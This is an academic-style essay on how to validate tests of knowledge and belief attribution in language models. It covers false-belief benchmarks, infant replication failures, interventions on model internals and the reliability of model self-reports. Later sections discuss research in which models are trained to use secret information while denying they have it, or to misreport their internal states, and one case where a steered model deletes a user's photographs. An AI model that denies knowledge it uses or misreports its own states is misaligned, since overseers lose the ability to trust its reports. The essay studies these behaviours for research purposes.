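A model can also answer correctly by choosing the most plausible location. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives a hypothetical story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because people usually keep forks there. Starting the fork in the bedroom in half of the stories would expose this.

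Results should also stay the same when a story is reworded without changing the situation, and they should change when a small edit alters what a character can know. In one well-known story, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn that is labelled "chocolate". Several models correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate, but they still predicted this when the bag was transparent. Hu and colleagues point out that people also did worse on altered stories of this kind, though not as badly as the models. A model's failure on an altered story may therefore mean that the story is harder, so researchers need to test people on it too.

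To guard against lucky results, researchers need to repeat a test with new stories, other models and preferably another team. Rerunning an open-weight model on the same text shows very little, because it gives essentially the same probabilities each time. Closed models add another problem, because a company can update a model after researchers publish its mistakes. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test, since the model may learn those particular answers without getting better at the task in general.

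Different tests of the same ability should agree with each other more than they agree with tests of something else. Psychologists call the first requirement convergent validity and the second discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes the simplest mathematical model of this, the latent factor model. In its basic form, each test score is partly the shared ability and partly error:

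score = λ × ability + error

Here λ is the strength of the link between the test and the ability. If the test scores and the ability are standardized and the errors are independent, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. If a recall test and an action test both depend on knowledge attribution with a λ of 0.7, they should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and each should correlate less with a grammar test. However, larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so even unrelated tests will correlate across a sample of models. Comparing models of similar size is more informative, as is checking whether a model does poorly on the same stories in both tests.

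A test's results can also agree with the order in which abilities should appear during training. Rivière and colleagues found that OLMo 2 13B generally became good at reporting where an object was before it improved at predicting where a misinformed character would look. This is the expected order if tracking beliefs depends on tracking the basic facts.

The last check is whether the model's answers causally depend on an internal representation of what a character knows. Scores may vary with the character's knowledge without depending on such a representation. With an open-weight model, researchers can test this by changing the internal state directly and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted.

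### How the four tests do

The table applies the seven checks to the recall task, the false-belief stories that use word probabilities, priming and the related speed tests, and tests of predicted or recommended actions. The first entry in each cell is for people and the second is for models. "Mixed" means the evidence is incomplete or inconsistent, and a dash means no result is known.

| Check (people / models) | Recall | Word probability | Priming and speed | Action |
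|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known contrast | passed / – | passed / mixed | mixed / mixed | passed / mixed |
| Justification as well as truth | mixed / – | – / – | – / – | mixed / – |
| Word frequency and plausibility | – / – | mixed / mixed | mixed / – | – / – |
| Rewording | mixed / – | mixed / mixed | passed / – | mixed / mixed |
| Repeatability | mixed / – | – / passed | mixed / – | mixed / passed |
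| Agreement with other measures | mixed / – | mixed / mixed | – / – | mixed / mixed |
| Causal test | – / – | – / mixed | – / – | – / – |

Some of these entries are more favorable than the evidence warrants. Priming is rated "mixed" for a known contrast because related words prime each other in people and in BERT, but those experiments did not involve knowledge. The human entry for action tests relies on stories that explicitly stated whether the character "knows" or "thinks".

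The most serious gap, in the second row, is that none of the four tests has shown that a model's answers depend on whether a character's true belief is justified. The best evidence of this in people is that counterfeit objects made them less likely to falsely recall the word "knew", and that jurors treated video evidence differently from a statistic that made the same conclusion equally probable.

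A long history of use doesn't replace validating a test. The false-belief task is over forty years old, but Rivière and colleagues note that it agrees only weakly with other measures in people and has limited power to predict other behaviour.

### A warning from research on infants

Research on infants shows how much can depend on the first check. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that where two-year-olds look shows that they are tracking another person's belief. The children watched a woman behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet put a ball in one of the boxes, then took it away while she was looking elsewhere. A light and a sound signalled that she was about to reach through a window, and most of the children looked at the window above the box where she would expect the ball to be.

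The analysis included only 20 children, but the result became central to the argument that infants track beliefs years before they can answer questions about them. A similar report on adults followed in 2009, and other researchers adapted the method for apes and monkeys.

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, later could not reproduce the result in 48 two- to three-year-olds or in a second sample of 78 children the same age as those in the original study. *Implicit Theory of Mind under realistic social circumstances measured with mobile eye-tracking* reports that other teams also had trouble replicating tests based on surprise and on interaction with the child.

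The closest replication, *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021), included two of the original authors. The team showed the original videos, with one sound changed, to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Many children looked away at important moments or failed a practice trial, which left 49 for the main analysis. Of these, 22 (45%) looked first to the side that fitted the woman's false belief, no better than chance.

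This result is hard to interpret because only 49 of the 90 attentive children (54%) looked to the correct side in the practice trial. The woman had seen where the ball was, so children could predict her action without considering false beliefs. Either the children were not trying to predict what she would do, or their eye movements didn't reveal their predictions. Kampis and colleagues therefore conclude that the method provides no evidence for or against the claim that two-year-olds track beliefs.

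The original study had the same weakness. It analysed only children who had passed the practice trial, to make sure they were predicting the woman's actions. But 20 of 31 passed, and if every child had looked at random, 20 or more would have passed about 7% of the time. So the rule may have selected children who happened to look the right way.

The latest large study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), began with the simpler question of whether people distinguish an agent who knows something from one who does not. Many laboratories together tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew where the other character was hiding or did not. The researchers measured which tunnel exit participants looked at before the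 chaser came out. The adults' looks differed clearly between the two situations, but the toddlers' did not differ as predicted.

Zimmer's (2025) dissertation, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, includes the full study. The toddlers passed the practice trials, so this time the method did elicit predictions. In the main test, they tended to look towards the hiding place in both conditions, and looked there more when the chaser was ignorant. For their first look, the data were 2.4 times as probable if the conditions differed as if they did not (a Bayes factor of 2.4), which is below the threshold of 3 that the team had set for substantial evidence. It remains unclear whether the toddlers could not tell knowledge from ignorance or whether something about the videos prevented them from showing that they could.

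For adults, this is good evidence that a looking test can detect the difference between knowledge and ignorance. It does not test knowledge against belief, or even false belief, which the researchers leave for later studies.

Zimmer also describes an experiment on the verbs themselves. Toddlers saw two animated characters point out different boxes, while a narrator said that one "knows" and the other "thinks" the object is inside. At 27 months (199 children) and again at 36 months (131), the toddlers looked more at the box of the character who "knows". After the narrator asked where the object was, they looked more at the other box, though this preference was weaker. Both results suggest that the toddlers noticed a difference between the verbs. A researcher who recorded only the second period might conclude that toddlers trust "thinks" more than "knows". A change in a model's log odds could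 mislead in the same way, so researchers should state the expected direction before they run a test.

### Whether tests for people work on models

Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. He argued that either language models had developed the ability to attribute beliefs or the tasks do not measure that ability in people.

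Hu and colleagues reject this choice with an analogy. To test whether a child recognises her reflection, psychologists put a red dot on her forehead and watch whether she touches it when she looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children. Similarly, Trott and colleagues raise the possibility that false-belief stories have different validity for people and for models.

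There is still a good case for using human tests. Specialists have usually written the stories carefully and tried them on people, so researchers know what a typical human result looks like. Using the same stories also lets researchers compare models with people directly. For some purposes, behaviour matters more than how it is produced. A company that sells a tutoring program needs to know whether the program correctly predicts what students know, however it does so. Ivanova accepts that good results can count as evidence of an ability if they extend across many varied tests, each with controls for shortcuts.

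The case against relying on tests that work well for people is that models have different shortcuts and weaknesses, so these tests can miss problems that only models have. A model may have read the test, or many stories like it. Bean and colleagues give an example from mathematics. The AIME, an American school competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. This makes sense for students, but it can hide a model's difficulty with large numbers.

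Translating a test into text can also change it. Children usually see a false-belief story acted out with dolls. In a written version, readers may take each detail as a hint because the writer chose to include it. If the text mentions that Sam can't taste what is in the transparent bag, a reader might infer that she has to rely on the label, whereas nobody watching the acted version would think about taste.

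Tests designed for people can underestimate or overestimate a model's ability. A long story with several characters tests memory and attention as well as belief attribution. Developmental psychologists have had the same problem. Young children who failed standard tests showed some ability when researchers made the tasks easier. Ivanova therefore recommends testing both people and models, instead of assuming that people would do well, and using the same conditions for both unless there is a reason not to.

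Much of the disagreement concerns what a good score means. Hu and colleagues observe that claims that models attribute knowledge or belief mostly rest on matching human answers, while claims that they do not mostly rest on evidence that models reach those answers differently. A model could match human answers and still reach them differently. Hu and colleagues would prefer research to focus on the computations behind the answers, but this standard is hard to apply because psychologists do not agree on how people reach theirs. People may use something like a theory of how minds work, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or respond more directly to visible cues.

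A well-controlled human test can show that a model attributes knowledge in the thin sense, but not that it has the human concept of knowledge.

### Using a model's internals to check a test

Suppose a model gives "box" a higher probability when John missed the move than when he watched it. A researcher can look for an internal state that differs between the two stories, copy it from one to the other and let the model continue. If the answer changes as though John had seen something different, the test score depends on that state.

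Early studies mostly looked for such states with probes, which are simple classifiers like the one that detects whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In 2023 Jamali and colleagues reported that models' internal activity carried information about whether a belief was true or false. In 2024 Zhu and colleagues found that probes could read a character's belief from a model's activity, and that changing this activity could steer the model's answers. The same year, Bortoletto and colleagues reported that information about reality appeared in the earliest layers and information about the character's belief in the middle ones. More recently, Prakash and colleagues traced part of the process by which a model answers a question about a belief. They found that the model retrieves information about what the character did, depending on what the other character could see.

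*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) reports experiments on how models keep a character's belief apart from reality. In a typical text, Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is red. The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the actual cup. The researchers intervened in several 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and in 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and OLMo 2.

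A model's activity at each word consists of thousands of numbers. Steele and colleagues used a search method to find a small component of this activity that controlled the colour in the answer. When they copied this component from the model's activity on a text about a red cup into its activity on a text about a blue cup, the model answered "red".

They then tested whether this component stored a belief or just a colour. A component found using questions about Anna's belief also changed answers about the actual cup, and its effect there was 87% to 95% as large as on the original questions. The component apparently stored the colour but did not determine whether the model used it as Anna's belief or as a fact.

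A second component, at the end of the unfinished sentence, made that choice. The researchers took it from a text about someone's belief concerning a different object in a third colour, and copied it into a sentence the model would normally have completed with the cup's real colour. In 100% of cases, the model switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and it never gave the third colour. A corresponding component for reality switched answers in the other direction. Using the wrong component produced at most 28% of the effect.

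Removing the belief component from OLMo 2 7B reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality component reduced its accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B also fell almost to zero, from 60% and 77%. Removing a random component of the same size made little difference. These results matter because a search method can find a component that changes an answer when researchers manipulate it, even if the model doesn't normally use it.

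The experiments also show why probes are not enough. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a probe at the colour word distinguished beliefs from facts with perfect accuracy, but the component that controlled the colour in the answer did not distinguish them. The information was present at that word, but the choice between belief and reality happened later.

Steele and colleagues also used stories that never state the belief. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting. Changing which painter Carol had seen changed the predicted belief in about 99% of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B. In the base models, a component identified using stated beliefs also had most of its usual effect on these inferred beliefs, and vice versa. These results make it less likely that the models were merely repeating a colour next to the word "believes".

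The evidence is limited to models that are small by current standards and to texts that followed a few simple patterns, mostly about colours. The base models needed worked examples before they could reliably separate belief from reality. Qwen2.5 7B reached the required accuracy on only one of five sets of texts, though the 14B version did so on all five. In the Qwen models, copying the belief component into a sentence that was already about belief also disrupted some answers, which suggests that the copied state did not quite fit its new context.

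### Knowledge and true belief inside a model

These experiments distinguish belief from reality, but not knowledge from true belief. They work because Anna believes the cup is one colour when it is actually another. If she were right, both components would lead to the same answer, and switching between them would reveal nothing. In one Qwen model, the component for belief also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", but these are non-factive, like "believes". The earlier studies, as Steele and colleagues describe them, concern beliefs and what characters can see, and none distinguishes knowledge from true belief, although another study may have done so.

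The method could be adapted for the two stories about Nora. A researcher would look for a component that differs between the story with the working watch and the story with the watch that stopped at three, then copy it from the second story into the first. If the component distinguishes knowledge from lucky true belief, "knew" should become less likely relative to "thought", but the model should still answer that Nora believes it is three and that she is right. To measure how much of the change comes from the word "stopped", the researcher could copy the same component from a story in which the stopped watch stays in a drawer.

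The researcher could then use the same component on the story about the lake. Copying it into the version with Ines's working strips should make the model less likely to say that she should take down the notice, but no less likely to predict that she will say the water is safe. If copying the component lowers the probability of "knew" but doesn't change the judgment about the notice, the component probably controls a choice between verbs. A change in both would be much better evidence that the two tests measure the same thing.

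## When a model's own account is unreliable

When asked, a language model might answer that a lucky true belief is not knowledge, yet write "knew" in stories about any character who turns out to be right, even by luck. Relying on the model's self-report (its statement about its own states, concepts or reasons) would then give the wrong idea of how it uses the word. An indirect test might correct this mistake, but only if the test is more trustworthy than the self-report.

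### How good self-reports are

People can tell that they are hungry without observing themselves, while others must rely on their face, their words or a measurement. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain what philosophers call privileged access. Models do not always have it. A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are, and a model that reflects on its own text judges this setting no more accurately than a different model that reads the same text.

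Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models' self-reports by altering the internal activity they were supposed to describe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he obtained a pattern for a word by recording a model's activity after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could plant "thoughts" in it, added one word's pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing and correctly naming the planted concept about 20% of the time when the pattern was added at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing planted, Anthropic's released models never reported a planted thought.

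When Opus 4.1 succeeded, it reported a planted thought before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own words. The patterns also did not make it say yes to unrelated questions. But the explanation beforehand mattered. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had noticed the concept.

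Other researchers have repeated the experiment on open-weight models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500. The figures for Qwen and Llama come from the layers that gave the best results.

| Model | Noticed a planted concept | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
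| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The open-weight models detected that something was unusual much more often than they identified it correctly. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. Because the models' identifications were usually wrong, a researcher can't rely on them to learn which concept a model uses.

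Models that report a planted thought may be detecting only that something is odd, according to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). The researchers added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its internal activity alone. The models often reported a planted thought in these trials too. Even when they could answer that someone had manipulated the text, the models could not reliably tell these trials from ones in which their internal activity had been altered. The paper does not claim that models cannot introspect.

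Some planted changes are also very easy to detect. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's activity during one of nine sentences and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. But a simple classifier applied to the model's activity was right 99.1% of the time. It had already reached 98.3% very early in the model's training, when the model's answers were still at chance, and it beat chance even on an untrained network. A model can therefore report such a change without any general ability to inspect its own workings.

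However, training may hide some of a model's ability. The last row of the table shows Gemma after the researchers removed an internal pattern that makes it refuse requests. They suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied that anyone had planted a concept, although its internal activity showed signs of detecting one. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

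Planted thoughts are artificial, so researchers have also studied models' reports about their normal behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models predicted these answers better than other models trained on records of the same answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison. They asked 21 open-weight models which of two sentences was better English and checked which sentence each model gave a higher probability. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random start.

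Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues' result may be due to the special training or to differences between the models. But they tested no closed models, and *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that the leading models have privileged access to how they would respond.

A concept of knowledge is a lasting way of sorting cases, so the most relevant self-reports are those about rules a model has learned. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices by weighing several features, with randomly chosen weights. The models could then state the weights accurately. So a model's description of its own concept of knowledge may be right, and researchers need evidence before they dismiss it.

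### An argument in three premises

The case for using an indirect test against a model's own account can be set out like this:

1. The model's behaviour depends on a concept.
2. Its report does not track that concept.
3. The indirect task does.

The closest experimental match to this pattern concerns pain rather than knowledge. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a pattern of activity associated with pain to open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. Earlier researchers had found the pattern by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Qwen2.5 32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. Yet when it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs 80% to 83% of the time with the pain pattern, compared with 16% to 29% with a sadness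 pattern. A classifier could also tell the two patterns apart almost perfectly just before the model gave its report.

**Does the behaviour depend on the concept?** The choices clearly depended on the pattern, because Ferrara added it himself. It is less clear that the pattern represents pain. It led two smaller models to complete sentences ending in "I feel:" with words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", but never with a word for physical pain, so a model that fails to say "pain" may not be misreporting anything. But the standard version of Qwen2.5 32B also said every time that nothing had changed, which was wrong whatever the pattern represents.

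For knowledge, this premise is harder to establish, because the concept would be the model's own and not something a researcher had added.

To show that a model's report fails to track a concept, a researcher has to change the concept and see whether the report changes with it, because one wrong answer is not enough. The test also needs several wordings, since a single document greatly changed the reports of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model. Ferrara varied the wording and, in some trials, kept the internal pattern active while the model answered. He also found that brief extra training taught the smaller models to report the pattern correctly on every new task, so the information had been available to them but they had not been using it in their reports.

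The choice about the photographs differed between the pain pattern and the sadness pattern, but someone who saw only the deletions could not have worked out that pain was involved. The results of an indirect test can depend on a concept without showing which concept it is. Stories about Nora have an advantage because a researcher can change one thing at a time, such as her evidence or whether she is right, and see which changes affect the verb.

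A more basic problem is how to tell which of two conflicting measures is wrong. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) discusses a similar difficulty with measuring how confident a model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, ask the question a hundred times and count the answers, or read the probability the model gives to "True". Keeling and Street argue that models may have degrees of confidence, and that all these methods might still fail to measure them. Similarly, the log odds of "knew" describe the model's word choice. If they conflict with the model's own account of knowledge, we need a third kind of evidence to show which one reflects the concept behind its behaviour.

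### Other reasons for a gap

Training a model to give approved answers can change its stated answers without changing its choices on an indirect test, as happened when Zhao and colleagues trained models against stereotypes. A model might similarly have learned to give the textbook verdict on stopped clocks because human raters like it. Trained denial can also be part of why a model fails to report its internal states, since removing the refusal pattern helped Gemma report planted concepts. But it is not always the main reason, because the Qwen models Ferrara tested still did not name the pain pattern after extra training had removed their standard denial of having feelings.

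A model may also be playing a role. When it continues a story, it may use "knew" as a careless narrator would, and when it defines knowledge, it may answer as a philosophy tutor would. The two answers differ, and neither is obviously the model's own view. The same problem arises with lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that if researchers tell a model to play a deceptive character, it is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or just following instructions.

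A model that recognises the test might write "knew" because human participants often did, which could create a gap between its stated definition and the verb it uses. It might instead choose the verb that fits its definition, which could hide a gap that would otherwise appear.

Finally, the two tasks may measure different things. The models in Song and colleagues' study did well both when asked about grammar and when scored by their probabilities, but the two sets of answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A gap this large can evidently appear even when a model hasn't been trained to hide anything and has no obvious role to play. A researcher could estimate the normal size of the gap by running the recall task and the direct questions on "gave" and "paid", since there is little reason to expect a model to misdescribe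 its concepts of giving and paying. Only a larger gap for "thought" and "knew" would suggest something special about knowledge.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking self-reports by looking inside the model. By its criterion, a self-report is genuine if the model uses some of the same internal computation to make a decision and to describe it. If a model used none of the same computation to choose the word "knew" and to define knowledge, its definition would be more like a recited fact than a distorted report of how it chooses the word.

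### Planted facts and kept secrets

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by planting beliefs in a model themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, including that cakes should be baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They used persuasive prompts, direct edits to the model's parameters, and training on tens of thousands of invented documents that presented the claim as true.

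The indirect tests never mentioned the claim. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Models that had learned the claim from documents used it in these tasks, as did models that had only been given a prompt, but the edited models mostly did not.

Prompted models often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, or when the researchers told them to answer according to what they "actually" believed. Document-trained models usually kept it unless it was wildly implausible. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept claims given in a prompt, but they too gave up those claims more easily than document-trained models did. Indirect tasks can therefore show that a model is using a claim, but not whether it has adopted the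 claim or is only going along with the prompt. The same would apply to a model using an unusual concept of knowledge.

Even the document-trained models were not always consistent. One was taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used this law to solve physics problems, but it called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is therefore hard to say what the model believed, even though researchers knew what they had taught it.

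These models were willing to state the planted claims. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave advice that assumed the user was a particular gender but said it did not know the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word, and a third followed coded instructions that it would not reveal. The researchers first checked that the models could use their secrets in new situations. They then gave a smaller model the results of various questioning methods and had it guess each secret.

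The best methods had the model continue a text instead of answering a question. They let the smaller model correctly guess the user's gender or the coded instruction more than 90% of the time, but they rarely revealed the secret word. The gender result is less impressive because random guessing would be right half the time. The texts also called for the secret itself, so these methods got around the training to deny it rather than inferring it from an unrelated task. They are closer to a reworded direct question than to the recall task.

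Methods that read the model's internal activity worked less well when the model was refusing a direct question, apparently because it can refuse without using the secret. An indirect test of knowledge attribution therefore needs a task that depends on the difference between knowledge and true belief. A story in which Nora just puts on her coat may not depend on that difference.

Smith and colleagues argue that training a model to mislead does not settle what it believes. They compare some trained behaviour to an opossum playing dead, which misleads predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may likewise just be reacting to the name. To tell a habit from a plan, researchers have to change the circumstances. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One clue is whether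 it stops when its owner is clearly sceptical.

By this standard, the secret-keeping models have passed part of the test. The model that assumed the user's gender also correctly answered new questions that depended on it, so it had learned more than a fixed set of replies. But it may have learned separately to give such advice and to deny knowledge, without representing itself as knowing anything. Researchers can recover the information without ruling this out, but they would need to rule it out before claiming that the model misreports its own beliefs.

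### A model with an altered concept of knowledge

The most direct experiment would train a model to use an unusual concept of knowledge but describe the ordinary one, then see which concept an indirect test detects.

A good altered concept is one under which people know only what they have found out for themselves, so being told does not count, however reliable the source. Two stories can distinguish this from the ordinary concept. In one, Nora reads the time from the station clock. In the other, a guard who has just read the clock tells her the time. She is right and has good grounds in both. Under the ordinary concept she knows the time in both stories, but under the altered concept she knows it only in the first. "Any true belief counts as knowledge" would be a worse choice, because a test that responded only to whether characters are right would seem to detect that concept in every model.

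Slocum and colleagues' document method would suit the training. The documents could describe lifeguards who take down a warning notice after testing the water themselves but repeat the test if a colleague has only told them the result. These documents should not contain "know", "think" or similar verbs, because the model could otherwise pass the recall task by copying how the documents use them. A separate set would teach the description, for example by answering yes to the question of whether a person can know something from being told it. This set should contain no stories about particular characters.

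The experiment needs four models, one for each combination of behaviour and description. The indirect score below is the log odds of "knew" against "thought" when Nora reads the clock, minus the log odds when the guard tells her. All the numbers are invented.

| Concept taught through behaviour | Concept taught as a description | Says that being told can give knowledge | Indirect score |
|---|---|---|---|
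| Ordinary | Ordinary | 98% | 0.3 |
| Ordinary | Altered | 4% | 0.5 |
| Altered | Ordinary | 97% | 1.9 |
| Altered | Altered | 3% | 2.1 |

The first model's score is slightly above zero because writers may use "knew" a little more often for people who have seen something themselves. The effect of the behavioural training is the average of the last two scores minus the average of the first two:

(1.9 + 2.1)/2 − (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.6

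This multiplies the odds ratio between the two stories by e^1.6, or about 5. The same calculation for the description gives only 0.2. In this example, the indirect test identifies the concept the model uses, which differs from the one it has learned to give when asked directly.

If the scores followed the description instead, the indirect test would add little to asking the model directly. If they followed neither, the test might be too insensitive, or the training might have failed. New stories about what characters should do could show which. The training might also have taught only a rule about checking before acting, with no connection to the word "knew". A second version of the experiment could therefore teach the concept through verbs and test it through actions. If the concept carried over in both directions, the results would be much harder to explain as a narrow habit.

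Unlike the choice about the photographs, a further version would test whether researchers can identify an unknown concept. One team would give each of 12 models one of four altered concepts of knowledge, chosen at random. Under one concept, for example, a person's knowledge might lapse overnight unless they check again. A second team would see the four options and use only indirect tests to guess which concept each model had. Random guessing would get three right on average, and seven or more only about 1.4% of the time.

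Success would not fully answer Smith and colleagues, since the model could still have one habit for stories and another for definitions. Researchers could have the model compare the two by showing it its own story and asking whether the verb it chose fits its definition. They could also repeat the experiment with fewer and fewer training documents to learn how large a difference must be for the indirect test to detect it, since a model's natural concept of knowledge may differ only slightly from its description of that concept.
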